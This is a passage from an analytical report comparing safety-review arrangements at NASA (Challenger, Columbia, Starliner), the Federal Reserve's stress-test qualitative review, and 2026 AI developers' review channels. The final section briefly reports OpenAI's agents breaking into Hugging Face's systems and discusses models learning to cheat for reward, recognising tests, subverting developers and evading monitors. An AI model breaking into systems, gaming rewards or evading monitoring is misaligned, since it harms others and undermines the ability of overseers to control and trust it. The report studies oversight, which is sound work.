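Damage was not the same as disaster, since the shuttle had survived it seven times. A committee of the National Research Council worked through a similar problem in the National Academies' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*. It looked at erosion alone and estimated the chance that the first ring in a joint would erode at 31°F as 0.95. On earlier flights gas had blown past 7 of 24 eroded rings, and in 2 of those 7 cases the second ring had eroded too. If q is the chance that an eroded second ring then fails, the probability of failure for each joint is

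0.95 × 7/24 × 2/7 × q ≈ 0.079q

No second ring had ever failed, so q could not be estimated directly from the record. In July 1985, Boisjoly had written that if the first ring in a field joint never sealed, success would be a "jump ball", which suggests that q is about 0.5. With six independent joints, the chance that at least one fails would be 1 − (1 − 0.079 × 0.5)⁶, or about 22%. It would be 13% if q were 0.3 and 5% if q were 0.1.

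Dalal and colleagues estimated that the probability of a catastrophic failure at 31°F was at least 13%. Waiting until the joints reached 60°F would have reduced it to about 2%. On these figures, NASA should have waited unless a delay was more than about a tenth as bad as losing the shuttle and its crew.

The estimate has a serious weakness, because 31°F was 22 degrees colder than the coldest flight in the data. The National Research Council committee's 90% confidence interval for the chance of erosion ran from about one half to near certainty. Analysts after the accident also knew to examine temperature, whereas engineers in 1985 were considering the putty and leak-test pressure as well. A sceptical manager could have dismissed the 13%, but would have found it harder to dismiss a plot of all the flights, which required no statistical training and only data that NASA already had.

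So the request for a number was reasonable in itself. The effect of cold had not been measured properly, but it could have been. Months before anyone demanded the result, Boisjoly was asking for the staff and tests needed to measure it. The mistake was to ask for the figure a few hours before launch and then treat its absence as support for going ahead. Vaughan's explanation and the statistical one are compatible, because an organisation can insist on numbers when somebody objects and still neglect to collect or plot the ones it needs.

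### Columbia and the requests for images

NASA had a similar argument 17 years later. About 82 seconds after the shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, a large piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the impact on film the next day but could not tell how much damage the foam had done. They wanted the Defense Department to photograph the wing in orbit.

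The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported in August 2003, counted three requests for images. One came from Rodney Rocha, an engineer who helped lead the damage assessment team and asked whether NASA could "beg" for outside help. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, asked who had a formal requirement for the images, could not find anyone who did, and stopped the effort. Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and close to irresponsible, but did not send it to the managers responsible.

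Managers wanted evidence that the damage was dangerous before they would request pictures, but the engineers needed the pictures to provide that evidence. The board compared this directly with the reversed burden of proof in 1986. The engineers did have a calculation from Crater, a model that predicts how deeply debris penetrates the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Boeing's analysts applied it to a piece of foam hundreds of times larger than the pieces in the tests on which the model was based. It predicted serious damage, but the analysts discounted the result because the model usually overestimated. The demand for evidence blocked pictures that would have taken little effort to obtain and could have replaced guesswork on both sides.

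Columbia broke up during its return on 1 February, killing seven astronauts. Investigators later fired foam at a similar wing panel and made a hole about 16 inches across. The board thought a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but possibly feasible if NASA had found the damage early enough.

### An authority outside the programme

The board concluded that managers responsible for cost and schedule should not also decide which technical rules they could waive. It recommended an independent technical engineering authority with sole power to grant waivers to technical requirements. The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly, analyse trends across flights and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or programme cost. It might have stopped Mulloy from waiving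 his own launch constraint six times, and its trend analysis might have produced the missing plot.

NASA at first gave the authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to named specialists from 2005. In 2006 it replaced that arrangement with a broader one that still exists. The technical authorities now cover engineering, safety and mission assurance, and the health of the crew. Four features of NASA's rules protect them from programme managers:

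- Their funding does not come from the programmes they oversee.
- They report through NASA's field centres and its chief engineer, safety chief or chief medical officer, while programme managers report through a separate line. The two lines meet only near the top of the agency.
- A programme manager needs their formal agreement before accepting a significant remaining risk to safety. If the risk is to people, those people or their representatives must also consent.
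- Anyone who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or file a formal dissent. The two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations, and the next level of management decides. The dissenter can appeal as far as the administrator, who heads NASA.

NASA's rules require a dissent to have sound reasons, but not a numerical estimate. Under these rules, Boisjoly could have taken his photographs and the resilience results past Mulloy to Aldrich. A dissenter can still lose, because the administrator can overrule a technical authority, much as OpenAI's chief executive can reject the advice of its Safety Advisory Group.

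Unlike the board's design, NASA's version places many of the authorities at the field centres, close to the programmes they judge. This improves their technical knowledge and their chance of hearing about problems, but they may also depend on the goodwill of the people they have to oppose.

### The record since 2005

The most open test came before a shuttle flight in July 2006, when chief engineer Christopher Scolese and safety chief Bryan O'Connor recommended against launching because NASA had not yet redesigned some foam-covered parts of the fuel tank. Administrator Michael Griffin accepted the risk and overruled them. Scolese and O'Connor put their objections on record but did not appeal further, since the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. The flight went well, which does not prove that Griffin was right, but unlike his predecessors in 1986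 he knew exactly what his engineers feared. The objectors prevailed in February 2009, after a valve had broken on the previous flight. Nobody could yet show that another break would be harmless, so managers postponed a launch for several weeks while engineers studied the valve.

Nancy Leveson and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled the authority's first version in 2005 and were less sure that it would last. It remained effective for a long time in about three quarters of their simulations, but in the rest its influence rose quickly and then collapsed. The simulations depend on assumptions about how people in an organisation behave, but they showed a plausible danger that safety work would seem less urgent after a few years without an accident.

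The investigation of Boeing's Starliner spacecraft suggests that formal rights to dissent are not enough. Starliner took two astronauts to the space station in June 2024 on its first crewed flight. Several thrusters failed on the approach, and NASA brought the astronauts home in a SpaceX capsule after 286 days in orbit. In February 2026 the agency released an independent team's findings and classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category.

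One staff member told investigators, "I stopped speaking up because I knew I would be dismissed," according to Spaceflight Now's *Independent report sharply criticizes NASA management, Boeing for troubled Starliner flight* (2026). Another said that managers filtered out or dismissed views that did not fit the outcome they wanted. These anonymous remarks cannot show how common the problem was. But a formal process for raising objections handles it badly, because the process works only for people who think using it is worth the effort.

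Managers had a strong reason to favour the Starliner flight. NASA wanted two companies that could carry astronauts, and this goal sometimes overrode technical concerns, according to Aerospace America. The Space Review reports that Jared Isaacman, the administrator since December 2025, told staff that advocacy for the programme had "exceeded reasonable bounds". He also blamed schedule pressure and "decision fatigue" after more than 30 launch attempts, according to WLRN's *NASA chief blames Boeing, agency for failed Starliner astronaut mission* (2026).

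SpaceQ reports that the investigators also found a more basic fault in the lines of authority. The roles of Boeing, NASA's commercial crew programme and its space station programme overlapped, so it was unclear who decided what. Engineers outside the crew programme felt excluded from important decisions, while people inside it felt overwhelmed by outside advice. Both complaints may be fair, because more channels for objections can make it harder to see which ones matter, especially when nobody knows who has to answer them. Starliner's engines also lacked the required protection against two simultaneous faults during the burn that brings a crew home. The flaw dated from early in development, but nobody identified it until shortly before the crewed flight, so until then a technical authority could not have refused to waive the requirement.

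NASA at first allowed the crew programme to investigate its own Starliner test flight, a decision Isaacman called "inconsistent with NASA safety culture" (Wattles, 2026, *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a ‘Type A mishap’*). In July 2026 NASA's inspector general attributed Starliner's troubles to overconfidence, unrealistic schedules and the agency's poor knowledge of the spacecraft (Lenta.ru, 2026, *Отчет о Starliner указал на проблемы Boeing*).

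NASA did choose caution in the most dangerous decision and sent Starliner home empty. By then, disagreements over the astronauts' return had descended into what Isaacman called unprofessional conduct, but the argument reached people with the power to act on it, unlike the one about Challenger's seals. CBS News' *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight after astronauts got stuck* (2026) reports that NASA now plans to fly Starliner without a crew first. That flight should give engineers measurements of the thrusters before managers decide whether astronauts can rely on them.

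## The Federal Reserve's qualitative review of large banks

NASA's dissent process starts only when somebody objects, whereas the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the American central bank, examined unquantified safeguards every year as part of a decision about large banks. In its Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review (CCAR), which began in 2011, the Fed used a numerical test to check whether each bank had enough capital to survive a severe recession, and a separate qualitative review to judge whether the bank's managers could be trusted to work out how much capital it needed. The Fed could reject a bank's plans because of poor management, however much capital the bank had.

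Capital is the money that shareholders have put into a bank or left in it as profit. It absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. During the financial crisis of 2007–2009, regulators found that large banks had serious gaps in how they measured and managed risk. *Additional Actions Could Help Ensure the Achievement of Stress Test Goals* (2016), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how regulators and Congress responded. In 2009 regulators ran a stress test on the 19 largest banks, simulating how each would fare if the economy got much worse, and told ten of the banks to raise a total of $75 billion in capital. Congress made annual stress tests compulsory in 2010. By 2016 the Federal Reserve's Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review (CCAR) covered 33 banks with more than 80% of the banking system's assets.

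### The numerical test

Each bank submitted a capital plan that included the dividends it wanted to pay and the shares it wanted to buy back. Both take capital out of the bank. The Fed then estimated the bank's revenue and losses over nine quarters of a simulated recession, assuming that the bank kept making its planned payouts. In simplified form, it calculated for each quarter

capital ratio = (starting capital + revenue − expenses − losses − payouts) / risk-weighted assets

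Risk-weighted assets are the bank's loans and investments, with riskier ones counted more heavily. In 2014 the main ratio, capital to risk-weighted assets, had to stay above 5% throughout the recession, and several other ratios had their own minimums. Suppose a bank has $120 billion of capital and $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets. If it loses $45 billion in the recession, after counting revenue, and pays out $10 billion, it has $65 billion left. That is 6.5% of its risk-weighted assets, so it passes on the main ratio.

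Poor controls took longer to fix than a projected capital shortfall. A bank that was about to fail the quantitative test could reduce its planned payouts after seeing the Fed's preliminary estimates, as Bank of America and Goldman Sachs did in 2014 to pass.

### How examiners judged a bank

The Federal Reserve's *Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review 2014* (2014) lists four grounds for a qualitative objection to a bank's capital plan: the bank's process for assessing its capital is too weak, the assumptions behind the plan are inadequate, the plan is unsafe or unlawful, or the bank has left serious problems unresolved after supervisors raised them.

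Examiners assessed each bank against seven principles, which covered risk management, estimates of losses, estimates of available capital, the way the bank combined those estimates, its capital policy, its internal controls and its governance. They checked, for example, whether the bank's own stress scenarios reflected its particular business and whether directors questioned the results. They rated each principle from 1 (strong) to 4 (unsatisfactory). The ratings expressed the examiners' opinions of a bank's practices as numbers, but did not measure how much improving those practices would reduce the chance of failure.

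According to GAO, one team of examiners worked at each bank, while teams of specialists compared the same practice across many banks. The specialists provided a check on examiners who might have grown used to one bank's habits. A committee of senior staff reviewed the findings, settled the ratings and grouped the banks by quality. Recommendations then went through senior officials and the director of banking supervision to the Fed's Board of Governors, which made the decision. Staff weighed how serious, widespread and long-standing the faults were, and expected more of the largest banks.

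After an objection, a bank needed the Fed's written permission to make any payouts. In 2014 the Fed let banks whose plans it had rejected continue their existing payouts but not increase them. To get the increases, a bank had to make substantial progress on the faults and submit a new plan. For less serious faults the Fed could issue a "conditional non-objection", which let the bank make its payouts but required it to correct the problems by a deadline.

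### The objections of 2014 to 2016

The table lists every objection in the 2014, 2015 and 2016 reviews. The sources are the Federal Reserve's results for 2014, its *Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review 2015* (2015) and its *Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review 2016* (2016). The minimum ratio was 5% in 2014 and 2015. In 2016 it was 4.5%, using a slightly different definition of capital.

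| Year | Bank | Ground | Lowest ratio in the simulated recession |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Citigroup | Qualitative | 6.5% |
| 2014 | HSBC North America | Qualitative | 6.6% |
| 2014 | RBS Citizens | Qualitative | 9.0% |
| 2014 | Santander Holdings USA | Qualitative | 7.9% |
| 2014 | Zions | Quantitative | 4.4% |
| 2015 | Deutsche Bank Trust | Qualitative | 34.7% |
| 2015 | Santander Holdings USA | Qualitative | 9.4% |
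| 2016 | Deutsche Bank Trust | Qualitative | 30.1% |
| 2016 | Santander Holdings USA | Qualitative | 11.9% |

Eight of the nine objections were qualitative. The ninth was to Zions' plan, which the Fed rejected on quantitative grounds although it found no critical faults in the bank's planning. The qualitative review could give the Fed a reason to reject a plan, but could not make up for a quantitative failure. The Fed also gave conditional approval to Bank of America in 2015 and Morgan Stanley in 2016.

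In 2016 the two banks that the Fed rejected had the highest ratios of all 33. The rejection of Deutsche Bank Trust is the hardest to defend. In the 2015 simulation its ratio fell by only 1.9 percentage points, from 36.6% to 34.7%. The fall would have had to be almost 17 times as large to reach the minimum. Deutsche Bank (2015) responded to the objection by stressing its high ratios and noting that the unit held less than 5% of the group's global assets. The Fed had judged the unit by the standards for the largest banks because Deutsche Bank's American operations as a whole were large and complex. A year later the Fed also found faults in the unit's data systems. The numerical test relied on data from the banks, so a high ratio was less reassuring if those data were poor.

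### Citigroup in 2014

Citigroup wanted to buy back $6.4 billion of its shares and raise its annual dividend from 4 cents a share to 20 cents, according to Trefis' *Why The Fed Rejected Citigroup's Capital Plan* (2014). In the Fed's simulation, Citigroup's ratio never fell below 6.5%, even with these payouts. That year the Fed approved the plans of eight banks with lower ratios, including JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo.

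The Federal Reserve objected because Citigroup could not adequately project its revenue and losses under stress for important parts of its global operations, and because its internal scenarios did not reflect the full range of its business. Supervisors had raised some of these problems before, and Citigroup had not improved enough. The Fed said that no single fault would have justified an objection, but that the faults together cast doubt on the reliability of the whole planning process.

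Such faults could let the hypothetical bank with a ratio of 6.5% pass when it should fail. It has $15 billion more capital than the minimum, but if its foreign offices have overlooked $20 billion of possible losses, its true ratio in the recession would be 4.5%. Better forecasting would not raise the calculated ratio and might lower it, so a bank judged only on the ratio has little reason to look for the missing losses.

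The Fed did not say that Citigroup had overlooked losses on this scale, and it published no estimate of what the faults might cost. It also acknowledged that the objection partly reflected its higher expectations for the largest banks. Citigroup's plan passed in 2015, when its lowest ratio was 7.1%.

### Evidence that banks changed

HSBC and RBS Citizens, by then called Citizens, also passed in 2015. Bank of America resubmitted its plan that year, and the Fed did not object. But Santander failed three times in a row, and Deutsche Bank Trust failed twice. The threat of an objection may have pushed some banks to correct their faults, but it did not work quickly at every bank. The record is weak evidence that banks became safer, because the Fed both set the standards and judged whether banks had met them.

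GAO interviewed 13 of the 31 banks in the 2015 review and six smaller ones that ran stress tests but did not take part in CCAR. Several said they now assessed risk across the whole company, whereas separate departments had previously assessed their own. Some reported better data and more involvement by senior managers and directors. One CCAR bank said the tests had improved its pricing and investment decisions. Banks that compared the programmes generally found CCAR more useful than the stress tests required by law, and their own tests more useful than the Fed's.

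These were the banks' own accounts, and GAO did not measure whether they would lose less in a real recession. One of the smaller banks also said it used stress-test results in its strategy and pricing, so the reported benefits cannot all be due to the qualitative review. Fed staff told GAO that even without the tests, banks would have had to improve their risk management to satisfy ordinary supervisors. They were answering complaints about cost, but their point also makes the review's contribution harder to identify.

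The Fed credited stress testing with part of the rise in large banks' capital, from 5.5% of risk-weighted assets in early 2009 to 12.2% in early 2016. The rise is weak evidence that the qualitative review had an effect, since the numerical test gave banks a more direct reason to hold capital.

In its 2016 review, the Federal Reserve found that many of the largest banks had corrected technical faults in their estimates of losses and revenue. Many still fell short in identifying their risks, questioning their own assumptions and maintaining strong internal controls, and some had weak internal audits. Even under a review designed to look beyond the ratios, banks seem to have improved their modelling faster than their judgement and governance. Modelling may be easier to fix, or easier for examiners to specify and check.

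### Opacity, unpredictability and cost

Outsiders could see that a bank had failed but learned little about why. In 2016 the Fed said that Deutsche Bank Trust had deficiencies in risk measurement, stress testing and data infrastructure. GAO objected that the Fed did not explain what was wrong in any of these areas. The Fed also did not publish how it used ratings and rankings to reach its decisions. It sent each bank more detailed findings in a confidential letter, and RBS (2014) noted that banks could not disclose the status of a resubmitted plan. This made it hard for investors to judge how serious an objection was and for Congress to judge whether the Fed had been fair.

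McCarthy and Khan's *CCAR results surprise analysts* reports that the 2014 objections surprised some industry observers. Nearly all the CCAR banks GAO interviewed said that feedback from Fed teams was sometimes unclear or inconsistent. Most said that expectations rose every year while guidance was sometimes outdated or insufficient. The Fed had last published examples of good practice in October 2014, and it warned banks that following them would not guarantee approval. Its internal target for answering questions was seven business days, but several banks reported waiting weeks or months. Banks had about three months in each cycle to prepare their plans.

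The Fed had some safeguards against arbitrary decisions. Examiners received common training and used standard forms, and specialist teams compared banks with one another. Fed staff said they made the final judgement against fixed expectations, so even the lowest-ranked bank could pass. GAO agreed that this structure helped keep decisions consistent, but banks could not verify this because the Fed treated much of the process as internal.

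Six CCAR banks estimated the annual cost of their stress testing, which ranged from $4–7 million at one bank to more than $90 million at another. Another bank had about 500 employees with part-time responsibility for the tests and over 2,000 more who spent some time supporting them. These figures cover both the numerical and the qualitative work, though several banks blamed the qualitative requirements for the growth in costs. $90 million is about 1.4% of what Citigroup wanted to spend buying back its own shares in 2014.

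Banks also could not see the models behind the Fed's numerical test. Unsure how much capital they needed to pass, some held between $500 million and $15 billion extra. GAO found that the Fed relied on a single severe scenario and had not analysed how uncertain its combined models were. When a bank passed with 6.5% against a minimum of 5%, nobody could say how likely it was that the models' errors exceeded that margin.

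The Fed defended the qualitative review partly by arguing that a standardised test cannot fully capture the risks peculiar to each bank. A ratio also does not show whether managers would notice a new danger. Critics had shown that the Fed explained its judgements badly, but not that it should stop making them. GAO asked for better explanations and did not recommend abolishing the review.

The Fed acted on some of this advice. According to GAO's later record of its recommendations, the 2017 results described the roles of the ratings, rankings and examination teams. The Fed also gave clearer reasons for one conditional approval that year. It explained that the bank had ignored the possible effect of risks in one of its most important businesses, and that the bank's risk managers had failed to notice. This explanation was useful even though it didn't quantify the fault.

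### The withdrawal from 2017

By the time it made those improvements, the Fed had begun to narrow the review. In 2017, the qualitative assessment applied only to the largest and most complex banks (Federal Reserve, 2017). *Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review 2017* (Federal Reserve, 2017) defines the newly exempt "large and noncomplex" banks as those that had assets of $50 billion to $250 billion, had less than $75 billion in nonbank businesses, and were not among the American banks classed as important to the global financial system.

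In March 2019 the Board voted 4–1 to stop using the qualitative objection for most of the remaining banks, with Governor Lael Brainard against, according to regreport.info's *For 13 big financial firms, Fed won't use 'qualitative objection' in 2019* (2019). The decision immediately exempted 13 of the 18 banks in that year's review. ABA Banking Journal's *Fed to Phase Out 'Qualitative Objection' Component of CCAR Process* (2019) reported that the other five had foreign parents. A bank could leave the qualitative review by taking part in four annual exercises and passing the fourth. From 2021 the Fed would issue no more qualitative objections, except to certain banks that had received one the year before.

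The Federal Reserve (2019) said its reason was that the largest banks had improved their capital planning. Its results that June give this some support. The Federal Reserve (2019) did not object to any plans and found that many of the banks met its expectations, though it approved Credit Suisse's plan only on condition that the bank correct weaknesses by October.

It is reasonable to end an expensive review because banks have improved, but only if the improvement lasts. Banks that use stress tests to set prices and plan investments have their own reasons to keep doing them well, but those that improved mainly to avoid a public objection have less reason to continue once the threat is gone. The Fed said it would instead examine capital planning through ordinary supervision, which could still find the same faults but would not produce the annual public verdict that tied a bank's planning to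 its payouts. GAO had also asked the Fed to publish examples of good practice regularly. GAO closed that recommendation as "not implemented", explaining that it had meant to improve the qualitative assessment rather than eliminate it.

In March 2020 the Fed replaced the quantitative objection as well. Each bank must now hold extra capital, called a stress capital buffer, based on its results in the Fed's own numerical test. The quality of a bank's planning is no longer a separate factor in the annual decision.

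### Stress testing in 2026

The 2026 test covered 32 banks. Its scenario had American unemployment rising to 10%, house prices falling by about 30% and commercial property prices by 39%. The Federal Reserve (2026) decided in February to leave the banks' buffers unchanged until 2027 so that it could first correct its models in response to public comments. In June, *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reported that total capital had fallen less in the simulation than in any test since the 2020 reform.

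On 30 September the Board approved permanent changes by 6 votes to 1, according to Campbell's *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (2026). The Fed will invite public comment every year on its scenarios and on important changes to its models. From 2028 it will also base each bank's buffer on the average of its last two results. The Fed is now trying to make the numerical test more transparent, after ending a qualitative review that was also opaque.

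The Fed expects the changes to reduce yearly swings in capital requirements by about half. Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure for averaging alone. If x₃ is this year's result and x₁ and x₂ are the two before it, the average changes by

(x₃ + x₂)/2 − (x₂ + x₁)/2 = (x₃ − x₁)/2

Averaging a bank's results over two years makes its capital requirement steadier. If results vary independently from year to year, the average typically changes half as much as single-year results do. But a real increase in risk also takes longer to affect the requirement fully. If the simulated fall in a bank's capital ratio jumped from 3 percentage points to 5, the average would rise only to 4 in the first year.

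Governor Michael Barr voted against the changes. TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* reports his warning that they would significantly weaken the test, leaving it without credibility and no longer able to assess the largest banks' capital effectively. The Fed does not expect the changes to significantly affect the total capital that banks must hold. Even if it is right, banks that can study the models in advance may learn to choose risks that the models underestimate. Examiners in the old qualitative review could have objected to a plan that did this, even if the bank's ratio was comfortably above the minimum.

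## Review channels built or proposed for AI developers

In 2026 the leading AI developers were adding ways for people to raise safety concerns that no test had measured. They moved faster after July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. OpenAI also proposed that developers document the safety of certain training runs before continuing them.

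A review channel can protect an unquantified measure only if it accepts evidence other than test scores. Its value also depends on who the reviewers are, what triggers a review, whether reviewers can stop or delay a decision, and whether decision-makers must respond to them in writing.

| Arrangement | Evidence it admits | Who sits on it | Trigger | Power to stop or delay | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
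| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Anything bearing on the policy | One executive | Decisions under the policy | Decides with the chief executive | Reasons appear in Risk Reports |
| Anthropic's anonymous channel | Suspected breaches of the policy | Open to all staff | An employee's report | None | No known duty |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Risk Reports and briefings | Trustees without shares | Its own request | Must approve some Risk Reports | No known duty |
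| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Tests, safeguards and expert opinion | Senior staff | Referral from a safety review | Advises only | No known duty |
| OpenAI's board committee | Any safety concern | Directors of the OpenAI Foundation | Its own initiative | Can halt a release | No known duty |
| OpenAI's proposed safety cases | A structured argument with any evidence | Not settled in September | Continuing a frontier training run | The run should wait for the case | The case is itself written |
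| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems and talks with staff | Six METR employees | Continuous access | None | None, but METR can publish |
| OpenAI's outside assessors | Material agreed for each assessment | Staff of four organisations | Agreed assessments | None | None, but they can publish |

### Anthropic's officer, hotline and trustees

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has a role somewhat like that of NASA's technical authorities, but is much less independent. Jared Kaplan, the company's co-founder and chief science officer, took the post in October 2024. A co-founder can get several departments to cooperate, as the work on jailbreaks required. But he is also one of the people with the most to gain from a successful release, whereas NASA's technical authorities get their funding from outside the programmes they judge.

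Anthropic staff can report suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously, and can report the Responsible Scaling Officer's own conduct to the board. In March 2026 Anthropic published a revised reporting policy with more channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation, which may help an engineer who is worried but unsure of the rules.

The channel is still mainly a check on compliance. An engineer who thinks the company patches its laptops too slowly can report a violation if the delay breaks the ASL-3 security standard. If the company meets the standard but spends too little on general security, there may be no violation to report, because the goals in the Frontier Safety Roadmap are not hard commitments. The engineer can still tell a manager, but that manager may have set the budget.

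Outside reviews have a similar limit. Williams and Freund explain that a third party checks once a year whether Anthropic has kept its main procedural commitments. This reviewer can confirm that a Risk Report appeared on time without judging whether the security it describes is adequate. Version 3.0 of the policy set a very high bar for outside review of a report's substance, requiring it only if the report was heavily redacted and concerned a "highly capable" model.

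In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an external review of a Risk Report. The trustees own no shares in the company and can appoint a majority of its directors. They must also approve the reviewer and receive regular briefings. This reduces the risk of capture, since Anthropic's managers can no longer decide alone when to seek a review or who conducts it. A Risk Report covers overall risk and safeguards, so trustees who doubted the company's security practices could ask for a review without showing that anyone had broken a rule.

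The trustees depend on Anthropic's briefings to know when something deserves a review, and requesting one does not in itself stop a release. They have a stronger power when Anthropic decides to proceed partly because its models add little to the risk from other companies' models, since both the board and the Trust must then approve the report. The April change answers part of Williams and Freund's complaint that Anthropic judges its own progress, provided the trustees use the power.

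### OpenAI's advisers and the committee that can halt a release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of company staff, and the chief executive can reject its recommendations. The group can use expert opinion as well as scores, so it may consider an unquantified measure. But the process OpenAI described in November 2026 seems to make referral to the group optional, so a team that expects an awkward question has a reason to skip it.

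Google DeepMind also has internal councils, such as its AGI Safety Council, that review and approve a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025). The councils may consider all kinds of evidence in their review, but a concern about a model below the threshold does not trigger the procedure.

A memorandum that OpenAI agreed with California's attorney general in October 2025 covers the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Under it, the committee can require further safeguards or halt a release even when the company's risk thresholds would allow it. Directors could therefore stop a model because they thought the security team was too small or staff were afraid to speak. The power does not let the committee excuse a model that has failed a test.

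Such a power is useful only if the directors hear about the problem. They work part-time and rely heavily on management for information. At NASA in 1986, a concern about the shuttle's seals was not passed on beyond a point two levels below the people who could have acted on it. It is also unclear whether the committee would overrule the company. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in autumn 2026, but it describes this as its own decision to take more time to meet its safety standards, so the episode does not show what the directors would do if management wanted to proceed.

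### Safety cases before training continues

A safety case is another way to bring different kinds of evidence into one decision. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces these structured arguments to older safety-critical industries. The writer starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. For a training run, the main claim might be that a misaligned model could not do serious harm before somebody stopped it. One supporting claim would be that the model cannot reach the internet, and the evidence would be results from attacks on the barriers. Another would be that somebody would notice an attempt, which depends on automatic monitors and on whether a tired engineer answers an alert at night.

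On 28 September 2026 OpenAI wrote that "structured safety documentation should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and is rewarded for good results, so it can learn to cheat if cheating earns the reward. OpenAI published guidelines on what the documentation should contain.

The guidelines cover both safety work that can be quantified and safety work that can't. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends tracking whether models recognise that they are in a test, with thresholds that would block a run. It also recommends reviewing training data by hand, keeping tamper-proof records of agents' activity, and having someone on call to receive alerts from the monitoring system. Nobody has a figure for how much tamper-proof records reduce the chance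 of a catastrophe, but a developer that followed the guidelines would have to explain how it keeps them.

The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to later use of a model inside or outside the company. In September OpenAI was still working on a framework to make them formal practice. By 18 November it said it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing releases. That confirms the objection that such reviews cause delay, though OpenAI considers the delay worthwhile. Nobody has yet tested whether safety cases make frontier training safer.

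A safety case can become a formality, as one did in British military aviation. In 2006 a Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Its safety case had been completed the previous year. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers. The contractor had presented the work as finished with about 40% of the hazards it had identified still unresolved, and the independent adviser approved the work without reading the reports properly. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades.

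Judgement without numbers can become an excuse to proceed, as it did with the Nimrod's safety case. That case allowed every kind of evidence, but the people writing and checking it already believed the conclusion. An AI developer's safety case needs a reader who is willing to reject it, and OpenAI's September proposal left open who that would be.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work within a company with access comparable to an employee's. They could be that reader, and could also examine things that tests on a finished model miss. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests AI models, argues that for many risks a company's own procedures, safeguards and habits matter as much as its model does. Its examples are whether a company's monitors cover every use of a model and how the company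 responds to worrying behaviour. Both are hard to express as a reduction in the probability of disaster, but an embedded evaluator can investigate them.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the pledge on 12 September, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. Amodei said evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". But according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October because they feared losing trade secrets, though Anthropic had become more flexible with some evaluators by 8 October. Anthropic said this account did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports.

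On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received office space, company hardware and roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories but cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. METR can publicly disagree with a redaction, without revealing what Anthropic removed.

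For unquantified safety measures, it is important that reviewers examine a company's practices. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that embedded evaluators could assess how a company operates, verify that it keeps its safety commitments and identify blind spots. Verifying commitments checks compliance, but an evaluator looking for blind spots could also report that nobody is responsible for a routine security task, even if no policy mentions it.

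Other evaluators have fewer rights at Anthropic. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that helped build xAI's benchmark, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report. It has the lowest of three levels of access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider expanding those rights after the review. A new evaluator therefore relies on the company it is judging to grant it more independence, which may discourage harsh criticism early on.

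Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company admits the parallel is imperfect. One difference is that the Federal Reserve's examiners worked for an agency that could block a bank's payouts, whereas METR can publish a damning report but Anthropic could release the model anyway. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions.

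There is some evidence that published criticism has an effect. In April METR objected to Anthropic's summary of its staff survey as "0 of 16". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) no longer took issue with how the Risk Report presented the evidence, which suggests that Anthropic had corrected the presentation. METR still recommended a larger survey with more precise answers, and other evidence that might give earlier warning. But correcting a sentence is a small change for a company, and nobody yet knows whether an embedded evaluator could get a company to postpone a profitable release.

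### The narrower pilot at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose Apollo Research, METR and two other research organisations, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a defined task:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are to examine whether training rewards models for subverting their developers, whether models have attempted it, and whether anyone would detect the attempt.
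- METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and has a preliminary agreement to test the company's monitors.
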